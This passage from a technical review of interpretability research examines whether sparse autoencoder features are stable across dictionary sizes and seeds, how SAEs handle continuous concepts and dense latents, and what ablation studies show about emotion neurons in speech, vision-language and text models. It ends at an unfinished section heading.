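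The extra term made little difference to reconstruction. For the smaller CLIP model, explained variance fell from 86% to 84%. The term had a larger effect on which features linked pictures with captions. The team divided the part of the match between pictures and captions that came from shared features by the part that came from features specific to pictures or text. For the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.2. The paper says the ratio rose more than tenfold across models, but in its table, the ratio for the other five models rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9.

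The team also removed all the features specific to pictures or text and tested whether the model could still match pictures with captions in both directions. With the new dictionaries, performance fell by 0.02 or less in five of the six models, so the shared features were nearly sufficient. It fell by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the removal does no harm. Removing these features also almost closed the modality gap. Many of them seem to represent things that have no counterpart in the other modality, such as badly cropped pictures or patterns in names.

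Shared features were also useful for editing vectors. To get from a picture of a ruby to one of a sapphire, one can add the vector for the text "is not red but blue" to the picture's vector, but the result usually resembles neither a picture's vector nor a caption's. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the part of the text vector that shared features represent, the result was closer to the vectors of real pictures. Their experiments used the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the original vectors, and covered only models that, like CLIP, encode pictures and text separately.

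Rewarding a dictionary for shared features might create features that the model doesn't have. To check this, the team made artificial data from a known list of sparse directions and tried to recover them. When the directions for pictures and captions differed, the ordinary SAE and the new one both had a matching accuracy of about 0.82, so the extra term hadn't created false shared concepts. When the directions were the same, the new SAE scored 0.52 and the ordinary one only 0.29, so the ordinary SAE mostly failed to recover the directions even though the data was built from them.

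## The view that dictionary units depend on the dictionary

Dhimoïla and colleagues could check their dictionaries against the list of directions they had used to build their artificial data. Nobody has such a list for a real network, but one can train several dictionaries on the same activations and compare them. In practice, a dictionary's size and its random starting weights both make a large difference to the features it learns. They should make little difference if each dictionary recovered the network's own units.

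### Feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, the middle-sized dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen it in their one-layer model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

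Dictionary units could depend on the dictionary even if every concept has its own direction. A small dictionary has too few features to give each concept its own, so one feature covers a group of similar directions, which a larger dictionary separates. But in larger dictionaries, the sparsity penalty also favors adding features for combinations of concepts, even if the network represents the parts separately.

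*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this view with coloured shapes. Suppose a network has three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with six features can reconstruct any coloured shape using two of them. A dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square".

If blue and square have perpendicular directions and both are present with strength 1, the two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single blue-square feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty by 29%, so training favours features for the nine colour-shape combinations even though the network has only six directions.

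### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test for completeness, they compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something the smaller dictionary already captures, and if it falls, the feature adds something new. For example, suppose a concept has strength 1 in the activations and the smaller dictionary reconstructs 0.9 of it, for a squared error of 0.01. If the larger dictionary's feature for that concept contributes another 0.9, the total is 1.8 and the error rises to 0.64. If the smaller dictionary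 had no feature for the concept, the new one would cut the error from 1 to 0.01.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they counted a GPT-2 feature as new if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding new features tended to lower the error, while adding the others tended to raise it. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

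New features that duplicate old ones have to replace them. The team linked similar features across the two dictionaries and swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved from 768 features to 12,288 by alternately adding new features and swapping groups, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Some groups were ordinary cases of splitting. In others, one feature from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

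To see whether such features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries rather than the network's activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

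The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity settings, and different settings might divide the Einstein feature differently. Better evidence for the decomposition is that the parts closely resemble the features of an ordinary 3,072-feature dictionary, which Leask and colleagues had trained directly on activations. Small dictionaries leave out some features and large ones contain combinations, so there may be no size at which a dictionary is both complete and atomic. However, the study covered only two models, and its dictionaries were all much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

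Many features survive a change in dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 59% of the features in a 512-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary it compared, as did 73% in a dictionary of 4,096 and just under half in one of 32,768.

### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero instead of using a sparsity penalty.

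Each feature in one dictionary was paired with exactly one feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine Pythia-160M dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

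The unmatched features scored lower for interpretability on average, but many were quite clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. A single dictionary will therefore lack some interpretable features that another run would include.

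Smaller dictionaries agree much better across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used five different seeds to retrain a 15-feature dictionary that describes whole sentences of a model's reasoning.

| Study | Features in the dictionary | Features matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
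| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models and training settings, so the trend within each study is more informative than the differences between studies. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap rises with longer training and falls as *k* increases. ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, and earlier work on small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found an overlap above 90%.

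*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, suggests that broad clusters of features may be more consistent than the features themselves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but few features were close to this average. Many had a match in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

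The unstable features (those that reappeared in at most 5% of the other dictionaries) fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments. To allow for the difference in frequency, the team switched off four unstable features for every stable one, but the unstable features still affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. A count of shared features may therefore make dictionaries look more different than they are in practice.

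Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries together span similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A classifier that recognised unstable features from their directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another. However, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768, or 450 to 500 dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

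The team reproduced the effect in artificial data whose true directions lay in a low-dimensional region. Different dictionaries found the same region but not the individual directions. Since this data did have true directions, disagreement between seeds shows only that an SAE may fail to identify a network's own units, not that the network has none.

### What happens to a noun's features

Small changes to the text can also change which features are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, kept the dictionary fixed and compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the features that fire on "shovel" to stay active and some features for "yellow" to become active too.

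The experiment used 200 such sequences, each with up to five adjectives, and measured features only on the noun's tokens. If 50 features are active on the plain noun and 20 of them become inactive when an adjective is added, the loss is 40%. Losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and they increased with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

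About 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers. Of these, around 80% had a value close to zero on the noun, so most had faded out rather than turned strongly negative. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause. Matryoshka dictionaries showed similar losses, even though their design should reduce absorption.

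These losses may come from the model rather than the dictionary. A transformer mixes information about the adjective into the noun's vector, so the model itself may represent a yellow shovel differently from a plain one. In the team's artificial data, where concepts combined by addition, wide dictionaries mostly kept the expected features. The losses are still a problem for anyone who treats the active features as a list of properties. The overlap between two words' active features was also a poor predictor of human judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but so were the model's original activations.

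### Concepts that form curves

Temperature, age and colour vary continuously, and a network may represent such a concept as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Some models place the days of the week around a circle, which we can use to illustrate what an SAE might do with a curve. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, so neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart.

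Four features can cover the whole plane if they point along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. Two are not enough because activations can't be negative. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday needs activations of cos 51.4° = 0.62 and sin 51.4° = 0.78, which add up to 1.41. The average total over the seven days is 1.27. If the dictionary instead has one feature per day, each day needs a single activation of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is 21% lower with seven features. Researchers call the seven-feature arrangement tiling because each feature covers one stretch of the circle.

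Suppose the activations also include times between the days. Midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday is 25.7 degrees from each, so the best reconstruction with one day feature has a squared error of sin² 25.7°, or 0.19. With fourteen evenly spaced features, the largest squared error is 0.05. A larger dictionary can divide the circle further, and the number of features for "day of the week" then depends on the dictionary's size.

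In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests checking whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that the concept is continuous. Each point on the circle of weekdays would still have its own direction, but there would be infinitely many directions and no obvious reason to prefer any seven of them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs handle such shapes, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes:

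- Capture: a small, fixed group of features spans the shape, and the same group reconstructs every point on it.
- Shattering: different features respond to different parts of the shape, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many overlapping features respond, and no small group is enough.

They prove that a dictionary can capture a shape that fits in *k* dimensions if it contains *k* features that span those dimensions and no two features in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more in absolute value. For a circle, *k* = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Neighbouring day features have a similarity of 0.62, so a dictionary that tiles the circle doesn't meet the condition. The theorem also assumes an ideal method for choosing activations, and an SAE's encoder only approximates one.

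The team first tested artificial data made of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. With a 512-feature dictionary, capture was best when about four features were active at once. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19, a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had added as many features as the shape's dimension would require. They conclude that the shapes are diluted across partly redundant features.

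Individual features often covered a limited range, such as one day of the week. Among the features for years, some responded to a decade, while others responded to any year ending in a particular digit. Features of the second kind don't cover a continuous range, and it may be more natural to treat the last digit as a separate concept.

To show that the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network's outputs usually change smoothly between any two nearby vectors, whether or not the concept is continuous.

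They also suggest that continuous concepts explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. But a circle alone can't explain many of the unmatched features when features are matched by decoder direction. If four features are evenly spaced in a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least about 0.71, which would count as a match. The explanation is more plausible for shapes that occupy many dimensions, where two sets of features can span the same space and still have few similar directions.

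### Which overlaps matter

Monday and Tuesday features that tile a circle overlap, but if they never fire together, neither affects the other's contribution to the reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure the interference between features *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij} = (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\; \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

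where $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are decoder directions of length 1, and the second factor is the average product of the two activations. It is zero if the features never fire together. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and both have an activation of 1, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and a third of it comes from the interaction.

The team trained four types of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time. During training, the overlap between directions increased overall while interference fell from its peak, so the dictionaries mainly separated features that fire together. In SAEs with the usual design, where the encoder and decoder have independent weights, interactions still amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, counting both positive and negative ones. When the team forced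 the encoder and decoder to use the same directions, positive and negative interactions largely cancelled.

How a dictionary divides activations among its features therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the network. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure does not reveal the network's true concepts and that feature splitting can change its value. The measure also can't show whether a concept is continuous. It helps explain why Bhalla and colleagues could group the features of one shape by how they fire together, but not by how similar their directions are.

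### Features that fire very often

SAE features are meant to fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These "dense" features are hard to label, and many researchers suspected they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by a dictionary's dense features from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again.

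The network's activations must therefore contain signals that dense features pick up. Sun and colleagues identified several of these signals. Some features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, while others raise the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. For an "R" feature, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. One pair of features is closely related to the model's uncertainty about the next word, and ablating the pair made the model more certain. Some other dense features in the same group had a negligible effect on this uncertainty, so their function is less clear.

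The number of dense features depends partly on the SAE. Most of those that fire on over 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A single line in activation space could represent both features in a pair, but an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs one feature for each half of the line.

A few pairs don't seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, the two features of a pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. The team steered the model with such pairs and used another language model to judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. Its judgments were uncertain about 5% of the time or less for every pair in the team's table when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. These features may mark whichever topic is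 current, although the team could not rule out a fixed meaning that is too abstract to put into words.

### The strong feature hypothesis

One can believe that networks represent many concepts as directions without believing that a list of directions describes everything a network does. The more ambitious claim, which critics call the strong feature hypothesis, is that each direction has a simple meaning of its own and that enough of them would describe the whole computation. Some safety proposals depend on a version of this hypothesis because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous.

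One objection is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. It is hard to say, for example, whether "greyhound" is a concept of its own or a combination of "dog" and something else. A larger dictionary doesn't settle this, because an SAE with enough features could have one for every training example. It would then reconstruct them all without showing what they have in common.

A network can also have knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. For example, a chess program might rank one move above another after searching thousands of positions, and there may be no single place in the program that contains the reason. Other internal quantities may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter is for by looking only at the inputs that raise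 it.

This view affects estimates of how many features are missing. Anthropic noted that a dictionary with 13 million live features included features for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah inferred that there might be at least a hundred times as many features still to find. That follows only if the model has a feature for each thing it knows.

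The argument against the strong hypothesis is mostly conceptual, and it doesn't show that any particular concept lacks a direction. It most weakens the hope of proving a model safe from a complete list of its features. Finding one dangerous feature, or using it as a warning sign, requires only the weaker claim.

### Better training and practical use

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from poor training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method made both ReLU and TopK dictionaries more similar across seeds, including dictionaries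 with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B.

Agreement between dictionaries can be misleading. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to examples in the data, had seemed to solve the problem. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), from the same team as *Aligned Training*, found that the compared runs had started from identical dictionaries, so their similarity at the end was no evidence that training had brought them together. Even dictionaries that start independently and end up agreeing could share a bias, such as the preference for one "blue square" unit over separate units for "blue" and "square".

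A dictionary can also be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A single broad feature may be best for detecting base64 text, but studying how a model handles digits inside such text requires a larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a practical way to divide up the activations. This view is reasonable for detection and steering, where one can test the result directly, but it doesn't help count how many units hold a concept.

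### Telling a poor dictionary from a continuous concept

If twenty features respond to one concept, the network may represent several separate things that the dictionary has divided badly, or one continuous thing that the dictionary has split into adjacent pieces. The two cases would produce different results, shown here for the days of the week.

| Test | Separate concepts, poor dictionary | One continuous concept |
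|---|---|---|
| Improve the training and compare seeds | The same features increasingly reappear | The boundaries between features still move, but the features together cover the same region |
| Enlarge the dictionary | Splitting stops once each day has a feature | Splitting continues into parts of days |
| Find times between days in the original activations | They don't fall in order between the days | They fall in order along a curve |
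| Move the activations from Monday to Wednesday | Monday gives way to Wednesday without Tuesday becoming likely | Tuesday becomes the most likely answer on the way |

The last two tests deserve more weight because they don't depend on a dictionary. The first test can give misleading results even with many seeds, since Gerasimov and colleagues obtained a stable region with unstable features from data that had separate directions. The second test can also give misleading results, because a large dictionary might add combinations such as "Tuesday morning" even when the network represents days and times of day separately.

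## Whether emotion neurons appear in later multimodal and language models

Everyone who studies a given network examines the same neurons, whereas dictionaries differ between training runs. Goh and colleagues found CLIP's emotion neurons mainly by looking at what activated them. Since 2025, several teams have searched for emotion neurons in models that generate text, and most have tested them by intervention, usually ablation.

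### Emotion neurons in speech models

The ablation tests described earlier (Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) covered three audio-language models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. These models take speech and text as input and answer in text. The speech came from acted conversations (IEMOCAP), the television series *Friends* (MELD) and podcasts (MSP-Podcast). For each clip, the model chose one of five emotions from a numbered list. The team shuffled the numbers every time so that a preference for option 1 would not favour any one emotion. The models were right on 45% to 65% of clips, compared with 20% for guessing.

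To find candidate neurons, the team recorded how often each MLP neuron fired for each emotion, using only clips that the model had labelled correctly. They then took the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion. The paper doesn't give the number of neurons, but each set probably contained between 1,400 and 2,800, because all three models have 28 layers and a layer in a model of this size usually has 10,000 to 20,000 neurons.

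The team compared four criteria for choosing the neurons. Three were mentioned earlier: entropy, firing rate for the emotion, and margin over the runner-up emotion. The fourth is the absolute difference between a neuron's firing rate for the emotion and its average firing rate over all emotions. The table shows how four invented neurons would score as candidates for anger on every criterion except entropy.

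| Firing rate for anger | For sadness | For each of the other three | Score by firing rate | By difference from average | By margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |

Firing rate ranks the first neuron highest, since it fires all the time. Difference from average ranks the last neuron highest, since its activity drops when someone is angry. Only the margin clearly ranks the second neuron highest, and that neuron is the closest to what most people would call an anger neuron.

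The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team set each group of neurons to zero. The first number is for the emotion whose neurons they zeroed, and the second is the average for the other emotions.

| Criterion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
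| Difference from average | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The random sets had the same number of neurons but not the same activity, so they are a poor control for the general damage that removing very active neurons can do. The sets for other emotions are a better control, because the team chose the sadness neurons by the same criterion as the anger neurons, so the two sets are probably similar in activity. On average, removing one emotion's set did little harm to the other emotions, which is good evidence that the sets differ in what they do.

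However, the rest of the network outside these sets also carries useful information about emotions. Removing an emotion's neurons from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lowered average accuracy on that emotion from about 46% to 33%, which is still above chance.

When the team instead steered the model by amplifying the neurons they had chosen by margin, accuracy on the matching emotion rose by 2 to 3 points and fell slightly on the others. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy rose by 2.73 points on the target emotion and fell by an average of 0.60 on each of the other four. With equal numbers of clips for each emotion, overall accuracy rose by only (2.73 − 4 × 0.60)/5 = 0.07 points. The model apparently answered with the target emotion more often without getting better at recognising emotions.

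Larger sets of neurons did more harm to the target emotion, but also to the others. The team needed only a modest number of correctly answered clips to select the neurons, and adding more hardly changed the effects. Many of the chosen neurons were in the first layer, with other clusters in layers 6 to 8 and 19 to 22. The first-layer neurons may respond to simple properties of sound, such as loudness, that happen to accompany anger.

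Emotion neurons chosen on one dataset might fail on speech recorded under other conditions. Researchers checked this in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by choosing neurons on one dataset and removing them while testing on another. In all six combinations, the removal still did more harm to recognition of the matching emotion for many of the emotions that the datasets shared. The strength of the effect varied, and it sometimes depended on which dataset was used to choose the neurons. The effect transferred worst for neutral speech, possibly because a model can choose "neutral" when it finds no sign of another emotion.

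### Speech in twelve languages

In August 2026, much the same team extended the work to other languages in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026). They added a fourth model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, and chose neurons separately in eight languages, again taking 0.5% of neurons by margin. They kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing.

The sets for the same emotion had little in common across languages. If a model had one anger neuron, it should appear in the anger set for every language. The Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was below 0.10 for most pairs of languages and never much above 0.15. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.10 share about 18% of their neurons, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but most of each set is still specific to one language. A strict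 cut-off exaggerates the difference, because a neuron just above it in English may fall just below it in Polish. The full rankings correlated, though only weakly in two of the models.

The team then averaged each neuron's standardised scores across all eight languages and subtracted a small penalty if the scores varied between languages. The table gives the harm to the target emotion minus the average harm to the other emotions, in percentage points over all twelve languages.

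| Model | Best set from one language | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.8 (English) | −9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.7 (Urdu) | −17.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −7.6 (Mandarin) | −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.0 (English) | −7.1 |

Combining languages clearly helped in two models and made almost no difference in the other two. Raising the penalty for disagreement between languages made the effects much weaker, approaching those of randomly chosen neurons. Selecting neurons that behave alike in every language therefore leaves mostly weak ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few strong neurons serve all languages.

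Zhao, Koehn and colleagues also estimated how much of the emotion-related variation in firing rates was common to all the languages. Among the top-ranked neurons, the common share ranged from 30% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 59% in MiniCPM-o 4.5. The rest may not be due to language, because the recordings for each language came from a single collection. They report that whether the speech was acted or natural mattered at least as much as how closely related the languages were.

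The size of an ablation effect also did not reliably indicate how universal an emotion's representation was. Removing neurons had the largest effects for anger, happiness and sadness, but neutral speech and fear had the highest common shares. The models rarely recognised fear even before ablation (MiniCPM-o 4.5 did so on only 0.8% of the fear clips), so removing neurons could barely lower their accuracy on it.

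### Neurons that respond to pictures and text

CLIP's emotion neurons were striking partly because they responded to both faces and printed words. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons of this kind, though not for emotions in particular, in LLaVA 1.5, a language model that receives pictures through a CLIP encoder. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through the model and recorded the activity of all 352,256 MLP neurons in its language part.

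For each neuron, the researchers took the 50 examples that activated it most strongly and counted how many picture tokens and text tokens pushed its activation past a threshold. Some neurons responded almost only to pictures and some almost only to text. Others responded to both, usually with matching content. One fired on the part of a picture that showed doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. Another responded to pictures of people walking or running and to the corresponding verbs.

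This suggests that a language model can have neurons that link pictures and words much as CLIP's do. But each description in the dataset appeared with its picture, and a transformer can carry information from the picture into the text tokens, so a neuron that fires on "doughnuts" after a photograph of doughnuts might not fire on the word alone. The classification also relies on the strongest activations, which show little about recall, and it doesn't test whether the model uses these neurons.

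### Tracing emotion through a vision-language model

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used interventions, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. They collected pictures with one clear emotion, including faces, animals, cartoons and emojis, and used an image generator to remove the emotion from each while keeping everything else the same. When they gave the model one version of a picture and asked it to continue a story from a neutral sentence, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", it wrote a sadder story if the picture was sad.

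For each of four emotions, the team computed a direction by subtracting the activations for the neutral picture from those for the emotional one and averaging the differences over many pairs. Adding these directions to the activations changed the stories most when it was done at layers 16 to 22 of the model's 36, with a peak at layer 19.

They then looked for the attention heads that produce these directions. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. The team ran the model on the neutral picture but replaced one head's output with its output for the emotional picture. They measured how far this restored the emotion:

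$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{neutral}}}{s_{\text{emotional}} - s_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the attention output at the chosen layer and the emotion direction. If *s* is 0.10 for the neutral picture, 0.50 for the emotional picture and 0.20 after the replacement, that head restores a quarter of the difference.

At layer 19, the important heads mostly differed between emotions, although sadness, anger and fear shared a group of them. By the last layer, most of the important heads served all four emotions. The team concluded that the model first detects signs of particular emotions and later uses a common route to express the one it has detected. As a check, they masked the heads for anger. This greatly reduced the anger in the stories, while masking the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

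To find neurons, the team identified the token each important head attended to most. They then estimated the effect of each neuron in earlier layers on the head at that token by multiplying the neuron's change in activation by a gradient, much like the attribution method described earlier for the word "sad". In their examples for anger, the middle-layer neurons represent likely causes or circumstances, such as "killing", while the later ones represent the emotion itself, as in "angry". The middle-layer neurons resemble CLIP's prison neuron, which contributes to "persecuted" but isn't an emotion neuron.

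The evidence that the model uses these neurons is weaker than the evidence for the heads. The team took the top 30 neurons for each important head, pooled them over all four emotions and multiplied their activations by 1.5. They give the size of this set as 3.36%, without an absolute number. On one test of emotion recognition, this raised the model's score from 53.9% to 59.1%, while amplifying the same number of random neurons raised it to 55.0%. With only the top 10 neurons per head, the score fell slightly, to 53.1%. In two other models, amplifying the neurons raised the average score over nine tests by less than a point. Because the team amplified a single set for all four emotions, the experiment cannot show that any of the neurons is specific to one emotion.

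### Text-only models

The smallest number of neurons comes from a text-only model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, asked Llama 3.2 3B to respond to everyday events with a given emotion and extracted a direction for each of six emotions. They ranked the neurons in each layer by their contribution to the direction:

$$c_j = g_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_e)$$

where $g_j$ is the activation of neuron *j*, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the vector that it adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and $\mathbf{v}_e$ is the emotion direction. When they set the top neurons in every layer to zero at the last token, the model's emotion score dropped sharply with the first two to four neurons per layer. Removing up to 128 per layer made little further difference. Over 28 layers, that is 56 to 112 neurons for most of the effect.

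The score, however, measures how far the activations point along $\mathbf{v}_e$, the same direction used to choose the neurons. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_e$ is 0.2, it contributes 0.6, and setting it to zero removes 0.6 from the score unless something else compensates. Some drop was therefore almost certain. It is interesting that so few neurons account for the drop, but the drop doesn't show that the model's text became less emotional. The ranking also doesn't compare a neuron's contributions to different emotions, so a neuron with very large activations could rank high for several of them. The ablated models were compared with the unaltered model.

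Wang and colleagues also combined neurons and attention heads into a circuit for each emotion. Adjusting these circuits made the model express the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for adding the emotion directions and 98.96% for asking the model for the emotion. The circuits are effective for control, but each combines many components, so these results are weak evidence about what any single neuron does.

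In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in Llama 3.1 8B to zero. Accuracy unexpectedly rose for five of the six emotions, by as much as 7.9 points for anger, and fell only for surprise. The researchers suggest that other pathways compensated for the zeroed neurons.

The selection method is another possible explanation. The paper's entropy formula, as printed, uses a neuron's firing rates without first rescaling them to add up to 1. It therefore gives the best possible score, zero, both to a neuron that never fires and to one that fires on every token, though neither is selective for an emotion. Zhao and colleagues did rescale the rates, but they still found no clearly selective neurons using entropy in two of their three models.

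Zheng and colleagues then tried weakening neurons instead of silencing them. They chose the 10% whose activations differed most between the target emotion and other text, and weakened them further whenever accuracy on a separate development set did not fall. The resulting settings lowered test accuracy by 8 to 14 points for every emotion. But weakening almost any large group of neurons until accuracy drops could produce a similar result, so the drop is weak evidence that these neurons encode emotions.

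Researchers also disagree about an earlier study, Lee and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?* (2025). Zhao and colleagues cite it as having validated clustered emotion neurons by deactivating them, while Wang and colleagues say that masking the neurons caused inconsistent or trivial changes.

### Why a group effect does not identify an emotion neuron

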